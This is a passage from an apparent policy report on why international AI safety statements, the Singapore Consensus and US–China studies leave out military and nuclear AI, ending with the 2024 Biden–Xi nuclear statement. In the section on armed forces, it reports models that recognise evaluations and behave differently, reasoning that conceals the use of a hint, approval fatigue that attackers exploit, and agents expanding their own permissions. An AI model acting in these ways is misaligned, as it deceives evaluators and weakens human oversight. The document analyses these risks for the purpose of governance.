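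Bengio, Hinton and Russell were in the working group of 18 that wrote the appeal, as was Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who signed the Oxford statement. Unlike the Global Call, the appeal includes the rule on military decisions in its main text and lists the scientists as its drafters. The rule does not name nuclear weapons, but it would cover a decision to launch one, which is clearly a life-or-death decision. Read literally, it is also stricter on conventional weapons than the "appropriate human oversight or control" that the Brookings–Tsinghua teams agreed on.

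The idea was already familiar to this community by 2025. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, published a pledge in June 2018 that the decision to take a human life should never be delegated to a machine. It has more than 5,700 signatures.

### The Nobel laureates' declarations

In July 2025, about 20 Nobel laureates and 60 nuclear experts met at the University of Chicago to discuss how to prevent nuclear war. Their *Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, has one paragraph on AI. It makes a general call for dialogue on the technology's scientific, legal and military implications, and three specific requests to nuclear-armed states.

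The laureates' first request is for "meaningful and enhanced human control and oversight over nuclear command and control". They apply this to the whole system, not just the final decision. They also want leaders to have more time to judge whether the information they receive, including any warning, is reliable and whether using force is prudent.

Their third request, which is based on human rather than machine fallibility, is that at least two individuals be involved in any decision to use nuclear force. American launch crews already work under such a rule, but the president does not. American practice may already comply if "involved" includes giving advice on a conference call, but requiring the second person's consent would end the president's sole authority. The declaration contains nothing specific about autonomous weapons.

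This declaration is weaker evidence of AI scientists' views than it looks. Two physicists, Brian Schmidt and David Gross, initiated the meeting, according to Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025). Pugwash, to which Gardels compares IDAIS, was one of the hosts, so it has taken up the subject that IDAIS leaves out. The Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War lists an organising committee of laureates, nuclear specialists and an observer from the Nobel organisation, with no AI researcher. Truthout reports that 129 Nobel prize winners have now signed the declaration. Their signatures show that eminent scientists worry about AI in nuclear command, but not whether the people who build AI share that worry.

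A second assembly, held at the Vatican in July 2026, brought the two communities together. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports more than 200 participants, including AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their Rome Declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), states that no organisation should start fully automated self-improvement of AI systems without the means to monitor and halt it, and that no automated system should take the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

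The participants also want a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. They do not define "reckless", so negotiators would have to decide which uses count. The word leaves room for AI that helps to clean up sensor data. Sun Chenghao's dismissal of a complete ban suggests that a treaty forbidding such uses would have little chance. The participants make two further requests that are more concrete, asking nuclear states to review how vulnerable their forces are to AI-enabled manipulation and governments to prevent malicious uses of AI in cyberattacks on nuclear infrastructure. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, whom Clarke quotes, called the declaration a useful starting point whose value depends on governments turning it into rules.

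The declaration covers both loss of control and nuclear launch in two pages. Less than two weeks later, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders issued an appeal with a different focus, which Clarke describes as the automation of AI research.

### The people who signed both kinds of document

Thirteen people signed both the Global Call and at least one IDAIS statement. Ten of them were among the roughly two dozen people who signed the Beijing red lines: Hinton, Bengio, Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Russell, Gillian Hadfield, Yi Zeng, Dawn Song, Xue Lan and Robert Trager. The other three are Tegmark, who signed in Oxford; Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, who signed in Venice; and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who signed in Shanghai, according to a list of IDAIS signatories.

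The links to the Nobel declarations are through two people who signed the Global Call but are not among the IDAIS signatories. Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia, helped to organise the 2025 assembly. He also signed the Rome Declaration, according to The Elders' *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026). Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, spoke on AI and war at the Vatican assembly, according to ANU's *Professor Toni Erskine speaks at Global Nobel Laureates Assembly*.

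Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Tegmark are not indifferent to military AI, since they helped to write a rule against leaving life-or-death decisions in war to AI. Bengio and Russell had signed the Beijing statement 18 months earlier, and both signed the London declaration in 2026, which again dealt with misuse by non-state groups. They evidently put different concerns into different documents rather than changing their minds, so an IDAIS statement is a poor guide to everything its signatories worry about.

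The evidence is weaker for the other nine. Their signatures on the Global Call commit them to the idea of red lines, but the examples about weapons are the organisers' own. None of the thirteen endorsed an explicit rule on nuclear command by signing the Global Call, and the four who drafted the Rome appeal endorsed one only by implication. The signatures also do not show the signatories' priorities, since someone who accepts eleven principles may care a great deal about one and merely have no objection to the rest.

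The gap matters most on the Chinese side. Yao, Zhang, Zeng and Xue are all among the thirteen, but none of them was in the working group that drafted the Rome appeal. As a result, the clearest statement on military decisions from IDAIS members comes from scientists based in North America. The silence of the four does not mean they are opposed, and Chinese security scholars have been willing to discuss the subject at length.

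## The Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report: how their scope was set

AI scientists have also agreed on documents much longer than an IDAIS statement, including the Singapore Consensus, an agenda for AI safety research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) is its second edition and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It counts as a cooperation list because the contributors also mark "areas of mutual interest", problems on which rival companies or states could work together while giving up little. They urge "the leaders of the global AI powers", who were due to meet in 2026, to agree on joint research and information sharing.

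Neither the main text nor its companion report on AI agents contains the word "military" or the phrase "autonomous weapons", although the contributors did not limit their work to civilian AI. Other limits they set explain part of the omission, but they give no reason for the rest.

### From Bletchley to Singapore

Some of those limits come from an earlier project. The nations that attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley commissioned a series of reports on the science of AI risk. The latest, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), reviews the evidence on the capabilities, emerging risks and safety of general-purpose AI. The term "general-purpose AI" restricts the kind of system but not who uses it, so a model that advises an army can qualify.

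Governments commissioned the report but did not control its text. According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a representative to an advisory panel, while the independent experts who contributed had full discretion over the content.

The Singapore Consensus describes itself as a complement to the International AI Safety Report that turns the report's evidence into a research agenda. It also uses the report's definition of an AI system. Xiao Qian's September 2026 agenda starts from the same report, which may also help explain why it left out nuclear launch, since a list of the risks of general-purpose AI has no obvious place for a pledge about it.

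### How the contributors worked

Singapore held its first International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety in April 2025, which led to the first edition of the Consensus. The second meeting took place on 18 and 19 May 2026, and the new edition followed in July. The lead writers were Stephen Casper of Harvard, Sören Mindermann of Cambridge and Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation. They drew research proposals from the International AI Safety Report and other recent lists of priorities, sent a draft to a 14-member steering committee and all the participants, and revised it several times after written and in-person comments.

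The contributors took part as individuals, but their affiliations show which institutions were close to the process. The Chinese institutions include Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, and the American companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. Several public bodies are also listed, such as the British, Japanese and South Korean AI institutes and a research academy under China's industry ministry. The list includes no defence ministry, armed force or American government agency.

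This procedure favours topics that nobody minds discussing. Casper and Mindermann say the text is meant to bring together points of broad agreement, and acknowledge that the contributors did not all rank the research goals the same way. An employee of a Chinese company or an American laboratory might have found it awkward to discuss military AI in a document with their name on it. This is a guess, since there is no public evidence that anyone proposed the topic and met resistance.

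Half of the steering committee (Bengio, Russell, Song, Tegmark, Xue, Yao and Zhang) had signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, and three of them had helped draft the Rome appeal's rule on decisions in war, so ignorance of the subject is a poor explanation for the scope.

Another committee member, Chris Meserole, had taken part in the security talks. Xu (2025) reported in the China Daily article *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use* that Meserole, now at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was a founding member of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. The Consensus he helped to steer covers neither the military accidents nor the nuclear scenarios discussed in that dialogue. Meserole was one of fourteen committee members and could not have set the agenda alone, and what he argued for in Singapore is not public. Still, his participation in both efforts suggests that a meeting's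 purpose can influence its topics more than its participants' knowledge does.

### The four research areas

The first edition divides the research into three areas, and the second adds a fourth. The four areas follow an AI system from its first tests to the accidents it may cause.

**Risk assessment** means finding out how severe and how likely a harm is. One method is the uplift study, in which researchers compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without access to a model. Developers use the results to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold that requires new safeguards.

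**Development** covers how to specify what a system should do, build it accordingly and check the result. For example, a developer can remove texts about biological hazards from the training data. In one experiment that Casper and Mindermann cite, filtering the data made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning the material later as methods applied after initial training did.

**Control** means watching a finished system and intervening when it misbehaves. Arms control specialists use the same word to mean human control over weapons. The two communities also use "escalation" differently. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese member of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, said at the event Xu covered that AI creates uncertainty which could lead to escalation between states. In the Consensus, the word refers to people raising a concern with their managers, or to a software agent expanding its own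 permissions.

**Societal resilience** is the new area. The contributors added it because a growing number of incidents had shown that preventing harm was not enough. It includes incident reporting, faster repair of vulnerable software and ways to identify AI agents online.

### Where weapons appear

A section for policymakers sorts the research into seven policy areas. Casper and Mindermann stress that the Consensus is not a policy document, so these are areas where research could help a government, not proposals for law.

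| Policy area | Examples of the research wanted | Connection with weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Harder tests of offensive ability; faster repair of critical infrastructure | AI as a tool for cyberattacks |
| Biological and chemical security | Uplift studies; screening of commercial DNA orders | AI as a help in developing weapons |
| Child safety and image-based abuse | Filters for training data; detection tools | None |
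| Mental health and consumer protection | Tests for models that reinforce harmful beliefs | None |
| AI agents in the economy | Confining agents to safe environments; defences against hidden instructions | None |
| Open-weight models | Retraining a model for harm before release, to see what it could do | Misuse of models that anyone can download |
| Loss of control | Tests that work even when a model recognises them; red lines | None stated |

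Weapons come first in this order, as in the early security lists, but here they are ones that someone might make or use with the help of a commercial model. On biology and chemistry, the contributors want to keep dangerous capabilities "out of novices' hands". They warn that a major AI-aided biological attack may be possible within months or years. They treat states as the defenders, and say governments may need to prepare for AI-enabled terrorism in the coming months.

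The contributors are less explicit about who carries out cyberattacks. One of their examples is a largely automated series of attacks in 2025 that used an Anthropic model. Anthropic titled its account "Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign", and the word "espionage" suggests that a government was involved. The contributors nevertheless treat the case as misuse of a product and do not discuss what states should refrain from doing to each other.

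The main text never uses the word "nuclear" in connection with launch decisions. The word appears once in a list of hazardous knowledge that evaluators should test for, alongside chemical, biological and radiological knowledge. Its other uses are in comparisons with civilian industry. The contributors cite reactor control and nuclear safety as fields with mature methods for preventing accidents, hope for guarantees like those that reactor builders give, and note that accidents set nuclear energy back.

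Two passages come closer to autonomous weapons. In one, the contributors ask evaluators to find out whether general-purpose vision models could let many people "use and misuse autonomous drones". They want early warning that this ability is spreading, and do not ask how an army should use it. The other passage cites a paper on responsibility for "killer robots" to support a remark about AI agents and accountability, but the remark itself does not mention weapons.

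### What the stated scope leaves out

Casper and Mindermann set two main limits on the scope of the Consensus. It covers technical research, not AI policy research, and it deals primarily with general-purpose AI. They conclude that narrow systems, such as self-driving cars, fall outside it. Neither limit mentions military AI, but together they exclude much of what security specialists discuss. The table applies both limits to four typical topics. Its judgments are inferences from the stated scope, since the contributors did not consider these cases.

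| Topic | General-purpose AI? | Technical research? | Within the scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pledge that a person will decide on nuclear use | Not necessarily | No | No |
| The design of a drone built only to find and attack targets | No | Yes | No |
| A hotline for incidents involving military AI | Not necessarily | Only the design of the reporting system | Partly |
| Tests for a general-purpose model that advises commanders | Yes | Yes | Yes |

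The first two rows explain why the best-known security topics are missing. Agreeing on the nuclear principle requires diplomacy rather than laboratory research, and many autonomous weapons are single-purpose systems. Their absence from a list of research priorities does not imply that these topics were considered unimportant.

The last row is harder to explain, because a general-purpose model in a military headquarters meets both conditions and its failures could be catastrophic. The contributors discuss models in software development, finance, mental health and social media for AI agents, but not in armed forces. They also do not apply their limits very strictly, since they use self-driving cars to illustrate how systems that are safe alone can fail when they interact. They could have included a military example without changing the scope.

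One passage could cover military AI as written. The contributors define loss of control broadly enough to include people who passively give it up, and describe a gradual version in which AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. Officers who came to accept every assessment their software produced would be giving up control in this sense, even if the software never resisted them. The contributors recommend research on how to keep meaningful human control over institutions, but they do not name the armed forces among them.

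### If armed forces use the same models

Some readers will object that a focus on general-purpose AI no longer lets scientists avoid military questions. It might have done so when armies relied on systems built for a single task, such as filtering radar returns, but it cannot once a military adapts the same models that companies and universities use.

The contributors' own findings support this objection. Casper and Mindermann estimate that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Users can modify them freely and run them without the developer's oversight. The contributors worry that criminals and terrorists could do this, but a defence ministry could too, on a closed network that no outsider would see.

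The objection shows that the scope is a poor way to separate civilian from military AI. The research can still be relevant to armed forces, because several of the problems in the Consensus would matter more in a command post than in an office.

Some models can recognise that they are being evaluated and behave differently as a result. Apollo Research, which tests models for developers, saw so much of this in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence about the model's alignment. An earlier Track II group agreed on practices for testing military AI, including testing under realistic conditions. But if a model can tell an exercise from a real crisis, even a realistic exercise may not show how it would behave in the crisis.

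A language model's written reasoning does not always show how it reached its answer. In one kind of experiment, models' explanations presented an answer as the result of reasoning when the models had used a hint, such as the correct choice always being "B". An officer who reads a model's reasons for judging a missile warning genuine could be reassured by reasoning that played no part in the judgment.

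The companion report on agents distinguishes oversight "in the loop" from oversight "on the loop", as Sun Chenghao did for nuclear command. It also cites evidence from companies that people who see many approval requests start to accept them without scrutiny. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit this habit with harmless-looking summaries. Software companies therefore already have the problem Sun worries about, that the human role could shrink to formal approval, though with far less dangerous decisions.

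The companion report's remedy is to ask for human approval less often, reserving it for actions that are risky, unusual or irreversible. This suits a launch order, which is all three, but is less suited to the earlier steps. A single sensor reading seems routine and reversible, yet a president acts on a warning made up of many such readings.

AI agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together, because one agent's error can spread to others or two agents can escalate in response to each other. A crisis between states that both use AI, as Melanie Sisson describes it, follows the same pattern. Researchers find such failures hard to predict without testing the agents together, which commercial secrecy already makes difficult when the agents belong to different companies. Two rival militaries would have much stronger reasons to refuse joint testing.

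That difficulty points to a better reason for leaving military AI out of a list of cooperative research. Casper and Mindermann use "area of mutual interest" to mean one where sharing has little downside. Their model is Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share safety information. Filters that keep bioweapon protocols out of training data easily meet this standard, because no developer benefits from having the protocols there. Sharing test results for a targeting system would not meet it, because a rival could learn from them when the system fails.

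The contributors recommend research on computer chips that can certify who is running what, where and on how large a scale, without revealing the model itself. They want this partly so that states can verify international agreements. Such chips might also narrow the gap by letting states check military software without the intrusive inspections that worried Colin Kahl. But each military would first have to put the chips in its own systems and trust that they disclosed nothing else, and the engineering is unfinished even for commercial data centres.

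Even full success in this research would leave some military questions unanswered. The controls in the companion report are for agents that malfunction or that someone has compromised or misused. They are not for an autonomous weapon that attacks exactly the targets its commander intended. Whether a state should field such a weapon is a policy question, and the contributors ruled policy out of scope, whatever kind of AI the weapon uses.

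## Two studies that chose cooperation topics by explicit criteria

The Singapore Consensus favours cooperation where sharing has little downside. Two studies from the spring of 2025 used more explicit criteria to choose topics. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, judged research areas by what a country might lose by working on them with a rival. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for concerns that already appear in both countries' documents. Neither group put military AI among its main recommendations. Both explain their methods, so readers can check whether military topics were assessed and rejected or not assessed at all.

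### The four risk tests

The first study has 22 authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Robert Trager, who signed the Beijing red lines, and Sören Mindermann, a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus. Others work at RAND and the Carnegie Endowment, where security policy is a main subject. The study defines cooperation as either coordination, in which countries pursue a common goal separately, or collaboration, in which they work on it together.

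They first ask whether joint safety research would make AI more capable everywhere. Safety and capability can be hard to separate. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it easier to steer and also more useful, including to someone with harmful aims.

Another criterion is whether cooperation would help one country catch up with the other. A country that believes it is ahead will not want this, even if both gain something. Evaluators often try to get the best possible performance out of a model on a dangerous task, to see what it could do in the wrong hands. If they shared their techniques, a rival could use them to improve its own models. One such technique, telling a model to "think step by step", also improved performance on many ordinary tasks.

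The remaining tests are about secrets and sabotage. Researchers may need detailed knowledge of a country's digital infrastructure to estimate how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do to it, and few governments would want a rival to have that knowledge. A partner could also abuse its access by hiding a backdoor (a secret way into a system) or by using shared computers for something harmful.

Bucknall and colleagues apply these tests to verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. They rate each risk as minimal, moderate or somewhere between.

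| Area of research | Advances AI everywhere | Advances the rival | Exposes secrets | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

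The ratings are reasoned judgments, not measurements, and the differences between them are small.

### Why verification and protocols came out best

Verification here means checking a claim about an AI system or the computers behind it, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model or whether the developer trained it on a particular dataset. Finding out something new, such as what the training data contained, is assessment. Checking a claim that both countries already know need not teach either of them much else.

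Some risk remains because inspectors in a data centre might see its hardware and security systems, and a country that helped design the checks could build in a way to fake its own compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. Some proposed hardware checks also would not require anyone to disclose the details of the chips.

Protocols are written procedures, such as the safety frameworks that AI companies publish or a common format for reporting incidents. They did best in the study because writing down what both sides already know creates no new capability, and neither side needs access to the other's systems. Their main drawback is that governments and companies use standard-setting to advance their own political and commercial interests. World Trade Organization rules that favour international standards help China justify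 imposing standards that Chinese companies pushed through a UN agency. The study treats such misuse as the exception.

Shared infrastructure did worse because a computing cluster built for safety research can serve almost any other purpose. Evaluations did worse mainly because of secrecy, since testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon draws on sensitive knowledge, unlike testing whether it produces false or biased answers.

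All four tests measure danger. The paper deliberately leaves the benefits of each area to later research, and warns that a worse rating is no reason to avoid an area. This favours modest projects, because partners who exchange nothing new run hardly any risk. The ratings are therefore a better guide to where rivals could safely begin than to where cooperation would do the most good.

### Nuclear cooperation as a precedent

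Much of the historical evidence in the first study concerns nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, the electronic locks on nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union. Both countries were safer if neither had an unauthorised detonation, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons. Bucknall and colleagues also cite the US–China agreement of November 2024, but they paraphrase it as keeping AI out of nuclear command systems, which is broader than a commitment about the decision to use the weapons.

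Their other main example, the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, shows how rivals can do joint research on a very secret subject. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the American and Soviet governments had not ratified it because they disagreed about how to check compliance. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, specialists from the two countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats. They agreed on an experiment in which each country would set off a nuclear explosion at its own test site and let the other measure it there.

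The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reported that technicians from both countries had worked together at the Nevada site since April 1988. The first explosion took place there on 17 August and the second at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Central Asia, on 14 September. In CORRTEX, the method the Americans preferred, the shock wave crushed a cable buried near the device, and the speed at which the cable shortened indicated the size of the explosion.

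This method suited rivals because it could measure the yield without revealing how the bomb worked. The American government praised the method's "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness" in a statement after the second test, kept by the Reagan Library (1988). A list of records at the National Archives includes an appendix on "anti-intrusiveness measures", so the teams had evidently planned what to hide from their visitors. The treaty was ratified in 1990.

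Van der Vink and Paine draw a less encouraging lesson in *Science & Global Security*. They say the wider negotiations produced new verification procedures and changed American attitudes to Soviet compliance. But they also argue that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainties of seismic monitoring, which detects explosions from a distance, as a fatal flaw. By their account, this dispute over measurement helped keep nuclear testing going. Governments could similarly use research on AI verification to delay agreement, by insisting on ever better tools first.

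Despite these precedents, the first study does not rate military topics. It covers research and development, in fields such as computer science and engineering, that makes AI systems safer or helps to govern them. This scope excludes a diplomatic pledge but not obviously military research, since the Joint Verification Experiment was technical work by weapons scientists.

Bucknall and colleagues chose four areas where cooperation was emerging or had prominent advocates. One of their sources for verification was the 2024 Venice meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, so their list is based partly on what AI scientists had already proposed. Testing military AI also had advocates, including the Track II group that agreed on 22 practices for it, but it was not one of the four areas.

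### An exercise: three military topics and the four tests

The ratings below show how military topics might have scored on the tests. They are an exercise, not a finding of either study. They add "high" to the original scale, which stopped at "moderate" because no topic required a higher rating.

| Proposal | Advances AI everywhere | Advances the rival | Exposes secrets | Gives openings for harm | Technical research? |
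|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pledge that a person will decide on nuclear launch | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal, without inspections | Minimal | Almost none |
| A channel for reporting military AI incidents | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal for the format, moderate for the reports | Minimal to moderate | Some, in designing it |
| Joint tests of target recognition | Minimal to moderate | Moderate to high | High | Moderate | Yes |

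The pledge passes easily because neither country gives the other anything. It rates well on secrecy only if it stays unverified, because inspections would make it the riskiest of the three proposals.

It also involves almost no research. The two governments would need research only if they wanted proof, such as a way to show that a launch order needs a person's consent without revealing how the rest of the system works.

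Designing the incident channel fits well under protocols. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries agree on what counts as an AI incident, how serious it must be before anyone reports it, and who should receive which information. Two militaries could settle all of this using hypothetical cases.

Real reports would be more sensitive. If one country admitted that its drone had mistaken a fishing boat for a warship, the other might learn how to fool the next drone. A government could also pass off a deliberate attack as a malfunction. Qi Haotian proposes that the two sides exchange a short list of facts, which would reduce the first problem but do less about the second.

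The four tests also do not cover the possibility that nobody answers, which is the most obvious way for such a channel to fail. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* (2026), Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls that when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defense secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a crisis phone line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

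In a joint test, both militaries could run their target-recognition software on the same images and compare how often it mistook a civilian lorry for a missile launcher. This would be real safety research and might prevent an accidental attack, but it would count as an evaluation, an area that already did worse on secrecy than any other except infrastructure.

The results themselves are secret because error rates would show which kinds of weather, camouflage or decoy defeat each system. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) explain that governments worry about such disclosures because a rival can target a known weakness, and because knowing more about an opponent's abilities may encourage the rival to take bolder hostile action. They compiled an earlier list of discussion topics using two tests that resemble those on capability and secrecy, and the list does not include military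 uses. But they point out that governments sometimes choose to reveal military capabilities, and that this has been stabilising in the past.

Joint testing could help the rival in other ways. A shared set of difficult images would give each military a benchmark for improving its software, and each might learn how the other gets the best performance from its own. If the teams exchanged models, either could study them for flaws or tamper with them.

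The ways to lower these risks also make the tests less informative. If each military tested its own software and kept the results to itself, neither would learn how reliable the other's system is. Bucknall and colleagues mention secure environments that keep the test data private. These would protect the test images, but a military would most want to hide its score.

Reporting only whether each system met an agreed standard would be a closer parallel to 1988, when the Soviet and American teams measured a single number against a limit already set by treaty. No agreed limit exists for errors in target recognition. Even if one did, a military could test one version of its software and field another, so the joint test would need a verification scheme before anyone could rely on it.

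Not all military AI cooperation fails the four criteria. The pledge meets them, but it falls outside the scope of a study of technical research. The joint tests are within scope but do not meet the criteria. Only the format for reporting incidents could have met the criteria and fallen within the study's scope.

### Common ground in Chinese and American documents

The second study, by Siddiqui and colleagues, looked instead at what both countries already care about. They collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including government policies and companies' rules for their own AI. They read these in the original languages, picked out 430 quotations, and labelled each with a code for the risk or governance approach it expressed. They then compared the two countries' codes to see where they overlapped.

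They adapted their codes from AGORA, a database of laws, standards and similar documents about AI. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues describe its coding process in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*. One person reads a document and decides which of 77 codes apply, using written definitions and sometimes examples and keywords. A second person checks the decisions. When separate pairs coded the same 21 documents, they agreed substantially overall, but much less on some codes than on others.

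Siddiqui and colleagues found strong or moderate overlap in concern about algorithmic transparency and the reliability of AI systems. The documents also overlapped on involving a wide range of people in governance and on using AI to improve safety.

*Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, January 2025), a policy version of the work, matches topics to the people who might discuss them. It recommends that governments talk about testing models for dangerous capabilities and keeping those capabilities from non-state groups. It suggests that standards bodies take up reliability and testing against attack, that industry groups discuss how to trace the origin of AI-generated content, and that newer ideas about safety go to Track II.

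The first study rates evaluations as posing a moderate risk of exposing secrets, while the second makes tests for dangerous capabilities a priority for governments. These recommendations are compatible if officials discuss methods in general terms and do not test each other's models, but a shared concern does not guarantee that countries can safely work on it together.

Similar wording also does not guarantee a shared concern. Kimmel warns that one government may use "security" or "controllability" to mean protecting users, while the other uses it to mean protecting domestic technology from foreign threats. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams wrote their glossaries because of this problem. Coding can show that both sides use a term, but the two sides have to talk to find out whether they mean the same thing by it.

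### How military AI dropped out

Military topics could have entered the second study through its documents or its codes. Its reference list contains nothing from a defence ministry. This is not conclusive, because the paper does not list all 44 documents, but a study meant to compare military policies would surely have cited some defence ministry documents.

American documents on AI were plentiful. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* counts 147 AI-related documents drawn from laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 111 come from the annual defence authorisation acts. The most common field of application is a combined category of military use and public safety.

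Adding these laws might not have produced a topic for talks with China. One directs the Pentagon to design a pilot programme that uses AI to manage aerial refuelling. Another calls for a draft policy on AI tools that intelligence staff can use without writing code. Such provisions show what the American government wants to do with AI, but give little indication of what limits it might accept.

The codes mattered at least as much. AGORA labels documents on five dimensions, including field of application, which covers defence. Siddiqui and colleagues report results only for risks and approaches to governance. Their closest category to military use is "dangerous capabilities", which concerns what a model can do. That category suits a passage about AI that helps make a biological weapon, but it does not naturally cover a rule about who may order a nuclear launch.

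A coding scheme that doesn't record fields of application can hide a military subject. In AGORA's guidance, Arnold and colleagues illustrate the code for evaluation with a provision that requires the secretary of defense to set performance objectives for the use of AI. Such a scheme would count that provision as support for evaluation, and nobody reading the totals could tell that it was about the armed forces.

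Siddiqui and colleagues also deliberately excluded international declarations. This is sensible for a study of what each country writes on its own, since a joint text would automatically create overlap. But it meant that the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, the clearest common ground on military AI, could not count as evidence. The researchers mention the agreement in the introduction to the January version, where they also say that they set aside topics that are too sensitive or bound up with existing tensions. That criterion could have removed some military subjects even if the coding had found them.

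In a survey for the 2026 article, Kimmel asked 13 experts to rate 12 possible topics for official US–China talks, including nuclear risk, by feasibility and by value in reducing serious risks. Some topics came from the work of Siddiqui and colleagues, and others from news coverage of the planned talks. Seven of the experts were former American officials who had taken part in dialogues with China, and six worked on AI safety or in Track II talks.

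The former officials thought productive talks were more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair flaws in open-source software. Renewed talks on nuclear risk were also among Kimmel's leading topics for feasibility and value combined, along with several topics concerning weapons of mass destruction, biosecurity and non-state groups.

The sample was tiny and came from Kimmel's professional contacts and their referrals. The former officials also knew that the US and China had reached a nuclear agreement before, which probably made another seem more feasible. But nuclear risk could do well in this survey only because it was on the list, and it had no comparable chance under the categories that Siddiqui and colleagues used.

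## The Biden–Xi statement of November 2024

Joe Biden, with two months left in office, met Xi Jinping in Lima on 16 November 2024, during an Asia-Pacific summit. They agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Siddiqui and colleagues left this single-sentence agreement out of their comparison. It exists only in the readouts that each government published, so small differences in wording matter.

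### The wording

The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) has three sentences on the outcome. According to the first, the leaders want to address the risks of AI systems, improve safety and "promote AI for good for all". In the second, which does not mention AI, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In the third, on military AI, they stressed that they should consider the risks carefully and develop the technology "in a prudent and responsible manner".

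China's foreign ministry published two English accounts of the meeting on 17 November. The main readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), is timestamped 08:28. A spokesperson's summary, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), followed at 12:04.

| Subject | White House | Main Chinese readout | Chinese spokesperson's overview |
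|---|---|---|---|
| Risks and safety of AI | "address the risks of AI systems, improve AI safety" | Absent | "deal with risks of AI systems, make AI safer" |
| Nuclear weapons | "affirmed the need" for human control over the decision | "stressed the need" for the same | "affirmed the need" for the same |
| Military AI | "prudent and responsible manner" | Absent | "prudent and responsible attitude" |

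All three texts use the same words for the nuclear principle. The main Chinese readout mentions no agreement between the presidents on the dangers of AI or its use by armed forces. The spokesperson added both points within four hours, in nearly the American wording, so Beijing evidently does not dispute them.

The Chinese-language readout, which Han and Yang reported for the state news agency Xinhua, links the nuclear principle to AI more closely than the English texts do. It covers both in one sentence, which begins with the two countries' dialogue on AI governance and ends with human control over nuclear use. The last clause is slightly ambiguous. It can mean that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, or that the two countries should keep to their decision that people control the use of nuclear weapons. The ministry's English versions use the first meaning.

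The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, noted that the nuclear line was the last sentence in the main body of the Chinese readout and suggested that this might reflect Chinese reluctance. The placement is weak evidence, because the paragraph on AI happened to come last in the list of joint outcomes. The ministry left out the sentence on military AI, and it could have left out the nuclear line too if it had wanted to play down the principle.

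Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the principle would appear "as an agreement" in the American readout (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). But the presidents affirmed a need, which is weaker than promising an action. Neither committed to changing anything, and the verb "maintain" implies that people already had this control.

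### How the two governments reached it

The United States, Britain and France had already gone further than the Lima sentence in 2022, when they jointly pledged to keep people in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. That pledge closely matches American policy. In October 2024 the Biden administration wrote an explicit prohibition into a national security memo, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. Washington was therefore asking China to accept part of what was already the American position.

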